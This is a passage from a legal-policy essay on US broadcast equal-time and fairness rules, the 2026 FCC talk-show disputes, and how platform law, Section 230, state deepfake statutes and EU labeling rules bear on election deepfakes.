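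The best evidence that mandatory replies can work comes from cigarette advertising. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations running cigarette ads must also give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations aired large numbers of free antismoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult fell each year until 1970. It rose again after January 1971, when a federal ban took cigarette ads off the air and the free replies largely disappeared. Health warnings and taxes were changing in the same years, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the messages.

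### Whether the doctrine chilled speech

Critics of the fairness doctrine thought stations would avoid controversy so they wouldn't owe anyone a reply. The FCC accepted this view in 1985, relying mainly on broadcasters' own accounts of programs and ads they had dropped, although the industry wanted the doctrine abolished.

In a 1997 paper, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa looked instead at radio formats and found that the share of AM stations with news, talk and other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to more than a quarter by 1995. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the doctrine produced more discussion of public issues. However, AM stations had other reasons to switch, because music was moving to FM and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute.

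Officials also used the doctrine against critics. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats under Kennedy and Johnson had organized reply demands to make right-wing radio programs too expensive to air. Fred Cook, whose demand for reply time led to Red Lion, had worked with the Democratic National Committee on his criticism of right-wing broadcasting. This evidence is more damaging than the format counts because it shows a party deliberately using a right of reply to harass its critics.

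The doctrine ended in stages. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write it into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August. The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted until a court ordered their repeal in 2000. The Zapple doctrine lasted until 2014. After the 2012 attempt to recall Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin, Democrats had complained that two Milwaukee radio stations gave airtime to Walker's supporters and refused it to his opponent's supporters. FCC staff rejected the complaints and concluded that Zapple had no legal basis without the fairness doctrine.

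### Miami Herald v. Tornillo

Pat Tornillo, the head of a Miami teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972. The *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate to a free reply as prominent as the attack and made it a crime for a newspaper to refuse.

The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1974. Burger reasoned that a forced reply takes money and space a newspaper would have used for something else, so a cautious editor might avoid controversy to be safe. He added that even if the reply cost nothing, the government would be interfering with the editor's choice of what to print.

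Burger's first reason in Tornillo was that a right of reply would lead newspapers to censor themselves. Broadcasters had made the same argument in Red Lion, where the Court dismissed it as speculative. The justices had no better evidence about newspapers in 1974 than about stations in 1969. The cases came out differently because broadcasters are licensed, so Tornillo is the starting point for judging a right of reply on any service without a license.

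In a short concurrence, Justice William Brennan understood the decision to leave open whether a law could require a newspaper to publish a retraction after someone proves in court that a statement about them was false and defamatory. That kind of law suits deepfakes better than editorials because a court can determine whether a recording is real.

### The January 2026 notice on talk shows

The FCC has changed its mind several times about whether a talk show is news. In 1960 it ruled that Kennedy's appearance on Jack Paar's *Tonight Show* was not exempt. It turned down Phil Donahue's program in 1980 and exempted it in 1984. Exemptions followed for Sally Jessy Raphael, Jerry Springer and *Politically Incorrect*. In 2006 FCC staff exempted the interview portion of Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*, after Schwarzenegger appeared on it and his Democratic opponent for governor asked for equal time.

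On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau issued a notice about these programs. It wrote that the Leno ruling applied only to Leno's show and that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify. It listed the factors that it considers:

- whether the program is regularly scheduled
- whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it
- whether newsworthiness, rather than an intention to help or harm a candidate, determines its format, content and guests

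The bureau invited programs to ask for a ruling if they wanted certainty. Some news reports described the notice as ending the exemption for talk shows, but Covington points out that such a notice cannot overturn earlier rulings.

The notice had an effect within weeks. In February Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS had instructed him not to air an interview with James Talarico, then a candidate in the Democratic Senate primary in Texas. CBS denied doing so and said it had advised the show that the interview could entitle Talarico's rivals to airtime and had suggested ways to provide it. Colbert released the interview on YouTube, where it drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. His nightly television audience was under 3 million, although a YouTube view can last only seconds.

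Both accounts may be true. A network's lawyers can discourage an interview without forbidding it by explaining that airing it could mean giving free time to a rival such as Jasmine Crockett. The fifteen-candidate problem can therefore arise with only a few candidates.

### The arguments for and against the notice

Daniel Suhr, who runs the Center for American Rights, a nonprofit law firm, gives the fullest defense of the notice in *The FCC's Public Notice on “Bona Fide News”*. He argues that equal opportunities is a specific command from Congress, unlike the vague public interest standard, and that "bona fide" requires good faith. If any program could call a chat with a candidate a news interview, the exemption would leave the rule with little effect. He also argues that the notice restores the FCC's practice from 1960 to 1980, and that Congress can require equal access for candidates if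 the Constitution allowed the fairness doctrine.

Opponents of the notice accept that the FCC has changed course before but object to how it did so this time. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, said the commissioners had never voted on a new interpretation. In a joint comment with civil liberties groups, The Future of Free Speech (2026) objected that the FCC was unsettling its own guidance without fair notice. RTDNA (2026), which represents broadcast journalists, argued that Congress deliberately left the 1959 exemptions broad to give stations more freedom to cover campaigns.

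TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, went further and argued that section 315(a) itself is probably unconstitutional. The group said the provision burdens speech in some media but not others, both for people who interview candidates and for candidates who refuse to be interviewed.

Suhr is right that a comedian's show looks little like the Sunday interview programs Congress had in mind, and a rule with no limit on its exemptions would mean little. But the motive test is weak because officials have to decide whether a producer invited Talarico because he was newsworthy or because the producer wanted him to win. A political appointee can reach either answer about almost any show, and can also choose which shows to ask about. Shepardson (2026), in *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*, reported ABC's complaint that the FCC was ignoring conservative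 talk radio.

A deepfake law's exemption for satire or news raises the same difficulty if it depends on the maker's motives. A court can apply such an exemption much more safely than an agency that also renews the defendant's license.

### The View

*The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, has a stronger claim to an exemption than Colbert's program because FCC staff ruled in 2002 that it was a bona fide news interview program. After Talarico appeared on it in February, the FCC asked KTRK, the ABC station in Houston, whether it had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether the show was exempt, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*. The FCC questioned a Texas station because a Senate candidate can claim equal opportunities only in his own state. In March, the FCC directed KTRK to petition for a new ruling.

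ABC filed the petition on May 7. The FCC (2026) then asked the public whether the show qualified and whether the equal opportunities law was constitutional. By July the agency had received more than 77,000 comments, most of which supported the show, according to ABC. ABC told the FCC that the First Amendment "does not permit the government to sit in an editor's chair", as quoted in Noveck's (2026) *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*.

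The inquiry changed the program before anyone ruled on the petition. Tani (2026) reports in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had been booking fewer candidates since February. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that the show then stopped hosting candidates in the months before the election, and that Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico went to YouTube, like Colbert's, instead of ABC's stations. This is better evidence of a chill than the FCC had in 1985, because reporters could count the drop in candidate appearances. It doesn't show whether broadcasters feared the equal opportunities rule or the officials enforcing it.

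ABC could reasonably fear the officials. The FCC ordered early license renewal for all eight of the network's own stations, citing concerns about the company's diversity practices. KTRK's license runs until August 2030, according to ABC's August lawsuit (ABC, 2026). Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review on November 25. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and wrote, "This is not a close case" (quoted in Commander, 2026).

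Terence (2026) reports in *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit* that the judge cited the inquiry into *The View* among her evidence but declined to bar the FCC from threatening the network over its content. The FCC plans to appeal. The order concerns licenses and does not change the meaning of "bona fide news." The January notice stands, and ABC's petition was apparently still pending in late November, after the election in which Talarico won his seat.

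### Whether a synthetic candidate counts as a use

The FCC has not decided whether a synthetic likeness of a candidate is a use. Three situations need different treatment.

**A candidate's own synthetic likeness.** Suppose Smith airs a Spanish-language ad with a clone of her own voice and AI-generated footage of her face. The FCC should treat the ad as a use because viewers recognize her and she chose to appear. Otherwise, a station could reject the ad for its content, and it would have to find out how every campaign makes its footage before it knew which rules applied.

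Paxton's attack ad, which shows a deepfake of Talarico, is a use by Paxton because he must approve it in his own voice or picture. Talarico can therefore buy comparable time to answer it. An unflattering picture in an opponent's ad is not a use by the person depicted. If it were, Paxton could claim free or paid time to answer his own attack.

The FCC counts a positive appearance even when the candidate did not arrange it, which is why stations worried about airing Schwarzenegger's old films. If a comedy show made a flattering deepfake of one candidate, Smith, the station might then owe time to her opponent, Lee. But section 315 applies when a station permits a candidate "to use" it, and Smith had no part in the deepfake. An actor's impression of a candidate has never triggered the rule, and a deepfake made without Smith's help is closer to an impression than to an old film in which she performed.

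A sensible test would depend on whether viewers can recognize the candidate and whether the candidate took part in or approved the depiction. It would treat old films more leniently than the FCC does now. The FCC tried a test based on the candidate's approval in 1991 and abandoned it in 1994, so the agency would need to explain why synthetic media justify another change.

### Reply time for the person in a deepfake

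The equal opportunities rule helps some deepfake victims more than others. Talarico could answer Paxton's ad, but he would have to pay for the airtime. Matching 100 spots would cost about $31,400 at the average candidate rate in Portland, Maine. If a PAC ran the same deepfake without a favorable picture or recording of Paxton, the rule would give Talarico no right to airtime. A federal candidate could still buy ads under the reasonable access rule, but not necessarily in comparable slots.

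Congress could amend section 315 so that anyone depicted in a deepfake ad could buy comparable time, no matter who paid for the ad. This would restore part of the Zapple doctrine for a narrow class of ads and cost stations little. Free time would help poorer candidates more, but it would also change how stations behave. A PAC that bought 100 spots for a deepfake ad at Portland's issue-group rate would pay the station about $94,500. If the station then owed the person depicted 100 free spots, it would give up between $31,400 and $94,500, depending on who would otherwise have bought them.

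Many stations would respond by refusing the PAC's ad, which they are free to do. That might be good if the ad contains a forged confession, but it would be bad if the ad contains a doctored crowd scene or an obvious joke. A campaign could demand free time over any of these, much as the organized reply campaigns of the 1960s did. A free reply should therefore require a sworn statement that the depicted speech or conduct never took place, and should not cover ordinary attacks.

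Seven days is also too long when a deepfake airs in the final weekend. The old political editorial rule is a better model. It required a station that planned an endorsement within 72 hours of an election to warn the opponents in advance. A station that learned from the buyer that an ad contained a deepfake could give the same warning.

The practical case for reply ads is stronger online than on broadcast, because a platform knows which accounts it showed an ad to and could send the reply to the same people, while a broadcaster can only estimate who saw it. The legal case is weaker, since a law ordering platforms to carry replies for free would have to overcome *Tornillo*. Publicly funded replies could also be challenged in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when rivals or outside groups spent more against them, because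 the payments penalized the opponents' speech. A state fund that paid for a reply each time a sponsor released a deepfake could fail for the same reason, unless courts treated it differently because the deepfakes were fraudulent.

A platform could choose to offer free reply ads under its advertising policy. The ads would reach fewer of a video's viewers when it spreads through news coverage, as the NRSC's Talarico video did. A reply would also remind some people of an accusation they had forgotten. But it could explain what really happened, which Spearing and colleagues suggested might work better than a warning that a video is fake.

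### Britain's free broadcasts

Britain instead bans paid political advertising on television and radio and requires the main broadcasters to carry short party broadcasts without charge. Broadcasters allot them according to a party's past and current support. In a general election a party usually qualifies for at least one if it contests a sixth of the seats. The party pays to make its film, which can last up to four minutes and 40 seconds.

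The British system avoids most of the problems described in this section. Money cannot buy more airtime, and a fringe candidate cannot claim as much time as a major party. The broadcaster also keeps some control over content. In 2001 the BBC refused to show a ProLife Alliance broadcast with images of aborted fetuses, and Britain's highest court upheld the refusal in 2003. An American station could not even move a candidate's ad with such images to late at night. A British broadcaster that objected to a deepfake in a party film would be in a much stronger position than the Houston station that had to run Paxton's deepfake.

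In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political broadcast ads by 9 votes to 8, in a case brought by an animal rights group whose television ad had been kept off the air. American courts would almost certainly strike down a similar ban. The British ban covers only broadcasting, so parties buy ads on social platforms, where they can show synthetic media to voters who never see the official broadcasts.

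Congress could still provide free airtime without adopting the ban. Every Senate nominee above a set level of support might receive, say, ten free minutes in the last two weeks of the campaign. A nominee could use them to answer a deepfake without first proving to a station or an official that it was fake, and no sponsor could complain that its own speech had triggered the airtime. Stations would object to the cost, and the time would come too late for a candidate who had already lost the primary because of a deepfake.

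## Applying the rule to online platforms

The social platforms where the NRSC's Talarico video spread need no license, so Congress has no license to attach the broadcast duties to. A platform does not have to sell a candidate advertising, charge the lowest rate or offer a rival the same terms. It may also delete a candidate's posts because of what they say, whereas a station that repeatedly cut off federal candidates could lose its license. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from a Canadian news site's lawsuit over its canceled Facebook account because Meta was acting as a publisher, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

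### Florida, Texas and Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida tried to give candidates something like the no-censorship rule online. Its law bars large platforms from banning a candidate during a campaign, with fines of up to $250,000 a day in statewide races. A Texas law of the same year prohibits the biggest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Trade groups for the platforms sued over both laws, and the Supreme Court heard the cases together as Moody v. NetChoice (2024).

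The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only social feeds and not the other services the laws might cover, such as private messages. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, also explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to show in a feed, in what order and with what labels, much like the newspaper editors in Tornillo. Under the First Amendment, a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views. She left open whether this covers a feed that responds only to what users click. The Florida case is still going. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* that the trial judge refused in June 2026 to decide it without a trial, even though he called the law "literally impossible" to obey.

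A state that required platforms to carry every candidate's ads would therefore probably lose in court. Moody also makes takedown laws harder to defend, since a state that orders a platform to delete a video is also overriding the platform's choice about what to carry.

### Section 230 and takedown letters

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, often ends a case before a court considers the First Amendment. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with that rule. It has exceptions for matters such as federal crimes and copyright, but none for elections.

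Stations have a narrower immunity than platforms, for a different reason. The Supreme Court protected WDAY because the station had to air Townley's speech. A platform is immune even for posts it was free to delete. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's libel partly because it policed its message boards. Congress granted platforms immunity to encourage them to moderate, rather than avoid that risk by leaving everything up.

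A takedown letter therefore has much less force online. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an anonymous user posted ads that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even after it knew about the posts, because a service that became liable on notice would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. A letter from Talarico's lawyers could make a Houston station liable for a PAC's deepfake if the station kept running it, but the same letter would not make Facebook liable for libel.

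The statute protects users as well as services. California's highest court relied on this in 2006 when it rejected a libel claim against a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A supporter who shares a deepfake could make the same argument against a state law that punishes anyone who distributes one, but the campaign that made the deepfake could not, because it created the content.

A platform also loses its immunity for content it helps to create. If an advertiser makes a deepfake with a platform's own AI tool, the victim can argue that the platform helped create it, but courts have not settled whether that argument succeeds.

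Section 230 immunity has also become more expensive to use. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided in August, the Ninth Circuit held that a service cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it this immunity. Cope (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services "big and small" will have to fight long, costly lawsuits over what their users post. A small platform might delete the post instead, as a cautious station would.

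### California's AB 2655

In 2024 California passed AB 2655, which required platforms themselves to act against election deepfakes. The law covered websites, apps and search engines with at least a million California users. Any Californian could report a post, and the platform had 36 hours to reply and 72 hours to act.

A platform's duties depended on the date. During the 120 days before an election, it had to remove realistic fakes that showed a candidate saying or doing something invented and that were reasonably likely to hurt the candidate. From six months before the election until that period began, it had to label them. It also had to find and remove copies of anything it had already taken down. Candidates and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties, but nobody could sue a platform under the law for removing too much.

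X sued, along with the video site Rumble and several political satirists. Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe the burden from the platform's side in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. X carries about 170 billion posts a year and received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, more than 1.2 million a day. The brief also repeats the trial court's finding that at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026, but its breakdown of that number includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law treats as election officials.

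X's better argument is that the individual decisions are hard. In August 2024 a Kamala Harris campaign account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip stopped just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump." The words were genuine, but the edit changed their meaning. A platform would have had three days to decide whether the clip was "materially deceptive content".

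Judge John Mendez struck down the law without a trial on August 5, 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). According to X's brief, he relied only on Section 230. He reasoned that deciding whether to take a post down is what publishers do, and that adding a label is like editing because it changes how the post appears. He also struck down the reporting system because it depended on the removal and labeling duties, and because it conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for filtering objectionable material. He permanently barred California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, and the state agreed not to enforce it against any other service that Section 230 protects. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, but he later struck down AB 2839, a companion law aimed at people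 who post deepfakes, on that ground.

California makes three main arguments on appeal, according to X's brief:

- AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so it does not treat them as publishers.
- Platforms do not have to search for deepfakes on their own, because they act only on reports.
- The platform's duty is simply to obey a statute, not to publish or withhold anything.

X answers that Section 230 bars laws that take away a platform's editorial choices, and that every state law creates a duty to obey it. These replies are strong, particularly in the Ninth Circuit, which has repeatedly treated removing users' posts as a publishing decision.

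California also draws on an older distinction in libel law between a publisher, who is liable for what he prints, and a distributor such as a bookseller, who is liable only if he knows what he is selling. A platform that ignores a report looks like a bookseller who knows. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a supporting brief that the state misreads the history of this distinction (Berry (2026)). Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether Zeran was right to extend immunity to distributors, so the Supreme Court may be more receptive to California's argument than the Ninth Circuit.

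California appealed on September 19, 2025, and the plaintiffs answered its opening brief in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by lawyers for one of the satirists. The Ninth Circuit has apparently not ruled. The Fifth Circuit has held that Section 230 preempts a Texas child safety law's requirement to monitor and filter online content, so a state in that circuit would face much the same problem.

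The ruling against labels has the widest effect. A state can require a station to insert a sponsor line in a state candidate's ad, but if Mendez is right, it cannot require a platform to add even one line to a user's post. Congress could, because a federal statute can make an exception to Section 230.

### X's challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law punishes people who distribute a deepfake knowingly or recklessly and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. It does not mention platforms, but X sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the law violated the Constitution and Section 230. In July 2025 the court paused the constitutional claims until an appeal in a related case, Kohls v. Ellison, ended, and let the Section 230 claim continue (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*).

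In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino threw out X's Section 230 claim for lack of standing, because X had not shown the law was likely to harm it (Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X's lawyer admitted in court that it had no evidence that it distributes deepfakes to influence elections. Provinzino wrote that X was "agnostic about a user's motivation" and took a "backseat role" on deepfakes, leaving users to add corrections (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X then amended its case, and Ellison has again asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

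The intent requirement let Minnesota avoid the problems California ran into, but it also means that Minnesota's law does very little to make a platform remove a deepfake without a court order.

### Washington Post v. McManus

Maryland tried in 2018 to extend something like the political file to the internet, after Russian agents had used social media to interfere in the 2016 election. Its law covered websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors, including newspapers' sites. Within 48 hours of selling a political ad, a site had to post the buyer's name and contact details and the price. It also had to keep records for state inspectors, including a copy of the ad.

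*The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and other publishers sued, and in 2019 the Fourth Circuit ruled for them in *Washington Post v. McManus*. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III wrote that the state was making news organizations speak and singling out political ads, which gave publishers a reason to stop carrying them. He thought the law failed even exacting scrutiny, the milder test for campaign finance disclosure. Unlike ordinary disclosure laws, which apply to people who spend money on politics, Maryland's applied to the neutral party selling the ad space. It was also poorly suited to the problem, because the Russian campaign had relied mostly on unpaid posts and on social networks, not on newspaper sites.

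The court ruled only on the publishers in the case and did not decide whether Maryland could impose the duties on Facebook or Google. A law that requires online records should therefore exempt news sites. The Honest Ads Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2017, would have required only platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors to keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 a year on political ads. Congress has never passed it.

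Some platforms responded to state record-keeping laws by leaving the market. In 2018, Google stopped selling state and local election ads in Maryland and in Washington State, where advertising sellers must let the public inspect their records of political ads. Facebook also announced a ban in Washington but kept accepting some of the ads without supplying the records, and in 2022 a judge fined its parent, Meta, $24.6 million. A state appeals court upheld the penalty in 2024. Withdrawal probably hurts candidates for small offices most, because they can seldom afford television.

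### What the platforms require

Most platforms adopted their own rules on AI in political ads between 2023 and 2024. The table gives the main terms of their published policies.

| Company | Sells U.S. political ads? | What users or advertisers must declare | Who applies the label | What is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including YouTube | Yes, to verified advertisers | In election ads, synthetic content that falsely depicts real or realistic-looking people or events | Google on the main YouTube formats, the advertiser elsewhere | Doctored political media meant to deceive |
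| Meta | Yes, to verified advertisers | In political ads, realistic media showing invented speech, people or events | Meta, once the advertiser declares it | Ads that should have carried a declaration but did not |
| TikTok | No, since 2019 | Realistic AI-generated content in any post | The user, or TikTok if it detects AI | Misleading fakes about matters of public importance |
| X | Yes, again since 2023 | No separate AI declaration in its 2023 ad rules | X, or users through Community Notes | Deceptive synthetic media likely to cause harm |

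Google and Meta rely on ad buyers to declare AI-generated content, as the FCC's 2024 proposal would have let stations do. But they define what must be declared more narrowly, so a color correction or a cropped picture needs no declaration. Their rules cover invented events as well as invented speech, which is more than most state laws cover. Unlike a station, they can also refuse a candidate's ad or suspend an advertiser who lies.

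YouTube separately requires people who upload realistic synthetic videos, including unpaid ones, to declare them. It puts the notice in the description, or on the video itself for sensitive topics such as elections. Meta adds an "AI info" notice to unpaid posts when it detects a marker in the file or the user declares that it was made with AI. A party therefore faces weaker rules on Facebook if it posts a video for free, as the NRSC did, than if it pays to promote it.

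A campaign that follows a platform's AI labeling rules may still break state law. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion piece by Divya Sridhar of the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, warns that a platform's AI label may not meet a state's requirements for wording, duration or records. Google's short notice, for example, does not include the statement Michigan requires that the speech or conduct did not occur.

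The companies can change these rules whenever they like. Twitter banned political ads in 2019 and lifted the ban after Elon Musk bought the company. A voter usually cannot force a company to follow its own policy. However, the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that Section 230 did not bar contract claims over scam ads that Meta had allegedly promised to combat, and a candidate depicted in an undeclared deepfake could try the same argument. The Canadian news site also sued for breach of contract and lost, so the argument may fail when the complaint is about a decision to keep or remove content.

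### Tests of the platforms' enforcement

Researchers at KU Leuven and New York University examined 33.8 million Facebook ads from 2020 and 2021. Among ads that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it caught, and 55% of the American ads it flagged as political were not. Declarations of AI use are harder to check than declarations of political content, because reviewers can see that an ad names a senator but may not notice that his voice is cloned.

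In October 2024 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight ads with false election claims to three platforms. TikTok approved four of them despite its ban on political ads, and Facebook approved one. YouTube approved half but would not run any until the buyer proved its identity. The ads did not depend on deepfakes, so the test measures screening in general. The results suggest that checking buyers is easier than checking content, as broadcasters have also found.

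Labels on unpaid posts are no more reliable. In 2025 the publication *Indicator* put more than 500 AI-generated posts on several major platforms, which labeled only about 30% of them. *The Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video to eight services that year, and only YouTube told viewers it was synthetic, in a description they had to open. X's Community Notes are slow and depend on agreement between users who usually disagree. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, studied 283 misleading election posts for which users had written accurate notes. X had shown the notes to everyone on only about a quarter of those posts. The sample leaves out posts nobody tried to correct.

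### Ad libraries and the political file

Meta and Google opened public archives of political ads in 2018. These archives are better than a station's political file in some ways and worse in others.

| | Broadcast political file | Meta's and Google's ad libraries |
|---|---|---|
| The ad itself | No | Yes |
| Price | Exact | A range |
| Audience | Times and programs | Ranges of views; age, gender and region |
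| AI declaration | No | Yes, on Meta |
| Requests the seller refused | Yes | No |
| Kept for | Two years | Seven years |
| Required by federal law | Yes | No |

The ad library is more useful during the campaign to a rival who wants to answer a deepfake, because it shows the ad and its audience. To check whether the seller is favoring someone, though, the rival needs exact prices and refused requests, which only the political file records. Leaving these out of the library matters less on platforms that sell ads by auction, since they have no fixed rate card, but an advertiser still cannot tell whether the auction treated both sides alike.

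Neither record covers unpaid posts, so neither would show much of the Talarico video's reach.

The easiest improvement would be to combine the two. Stations could upload the finished ad and a declaration of any AI use with each order, and a federal law could require large platforms to publish exact spending. McManus suggests that imposing the same requirement on newspapers could violate the First Amendment.

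### Provenance data and how it gets lost

Platforms can also look for evidence of AI in the file. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Software that follows it attaches a record called a manifest, which lists the tool that made the file and any later edits. The software signs the manifest cryptographically and ties it to the file with a fingerprint of its contents. If someone alters a frame without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches and the record fails the check.

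The manifest proves where a file came from, but it doesn't prove that the content is true. For example, a genuine camera recording of a staged scene can carry a valid manifest. A missing manifest doesn't prove anything either, because most files have never had one.

Manifests also disappear easily. Many services discard metadata when they compress an uploaded video. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file with no history, and anyone can delete the record on purpose. Sridhar warns that in political advertising this information gets lost as an ad moves among campaigns, agencies, AI companies and publishers. An editor who adds a caption in software that ignores the standard can accidentally destroy the manifest.

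Invisible watermarks last longer than metadata because they are embedded in the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID is built to survive cropping and compression, but a detector generally recognizes only the marks it was made to find, and a campaign can use an open model that adds none. Provenance data can therefore confirm that an honest campaign used AI, but a missing mark is poor evidence that an ad is real. The data is more useful for authenticating genuine footage, since a candidate whose real speech an opponent calls fake could produce the signed original.

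### The EU's political advertising regulation

The European Union requires platforms to do most of what American states have tried to require. Its regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, applies to anyone who publishes a political ad, online or offline. Each ad must carry a label that names its sponsor and the election it concerns and links to a notice giving the amount spent and the source of the money. Publishers must ask buyers whether an ad is political. Online, they may use a person's personal data to target political ads only with that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

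The regulation requires disclosure when an AI system chooses who sees an ad, but it leaves disclosure of AI-made pictures to the AI Act.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google said the definition of a political ad was too broad and that the company lacked reliable data on every local election. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Both still let politicians post for free. In September 2025 Liz Carolan, an Irish writer on technology and democracy, reported that seven years of Google's archive of EU political ads had disappeared from its public site.

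The companies left a market of 27 countries for much the same reason that Google left Maryland. A US commercial station cannot respond this way to a federal candidate, because the reasonable access rule requires it to sell the candidate time. Without that duty, heavy disclosure rules can lead platforms to stop selling political ads, and campaigns turn to unpaid posts that ad rules do not cover. Lawmakers should expect this and give platforms only small duties, such as passing on the sponsor's declaration.

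### The AI Act's labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. The company that supplies an AI system must mark its output in a way that software can detect, and the "deployer", anyone using the system professionally, must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake (European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the mark, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

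The definition is wider than any American state's except perhaps New York's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count realistic objects, places and events as well as people, and they do not require intent to deceive. The fake only has to seem real to part of the foreseeable audience, including older people or others who know little about AI. One of the Commission's examples is a generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech.

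The duty to label a deepfake falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides how to use the AI. If a party hires an agency and leaves the technique to it, the agency is the deployer and must supply the label. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it is exempt. Platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's content are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the labels. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks to elections. That act lists prominent markings on realistic fakes, whatever tool made them, as one way to do this.

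Satire still needs a label, but a lighter one. Its maker may disclose the fake in a way that does not spoil the work, but only if the satire is evident. If a video is both satirical and informative, the ordinary rule applies. The NRSC would have trouble on both points, because its video offers real tweets as information about Talarico. Its small, fading notice would probably fail too, because the guidelines reject labels that people can easily overlook and call for repeated disclosure when viewers may miss the beginning.

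The machine-readable marks have drawn more criticism. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that the burden will fall mostly on people who use the tools properly. This objection is stronger against marks on text than against visible labels on fake recordings of real people.

The act can apply outside Europe. The guidelines cover foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will see their output, and give posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. The NRSC's March video is exempt because deepfakes made before August 2 don't need labels (Reed Smith, another law firm). An American campaign that generated a deepfake in October and posted it on X without a label could have broken European law on a literal reading, though a European regulator would have little reason to pursue it.

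## Meeting the First Amendment

A state that copied the EU's deepfake label would have to defend it under the First Amendment. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled on free-speech challenges to election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, and the state has lost each time. All three laws let at least some people avoid liability by adding a label, so a drafter cannot assume that allowing labeled deepfakes makes a law constitutional.

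An AI label resembles both a sponsorship disclosure and a message written by the government, which courts treat very differently. The Supreme Court has repeatedly let governments make political advertisers say who paid for an ad, but it has protected speakers who refuse to deliver a message that the government wrote. It has also protected many false statements.

### Strict and exacting scrutiny

A court first decides how strictly to review a speech law. Laws that single out speech by its topic or message get strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test, and those that favor one side of an argument, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination, almost never do. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an Arizona town's sign code that treated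 political signs better than signs directing people to a church service.

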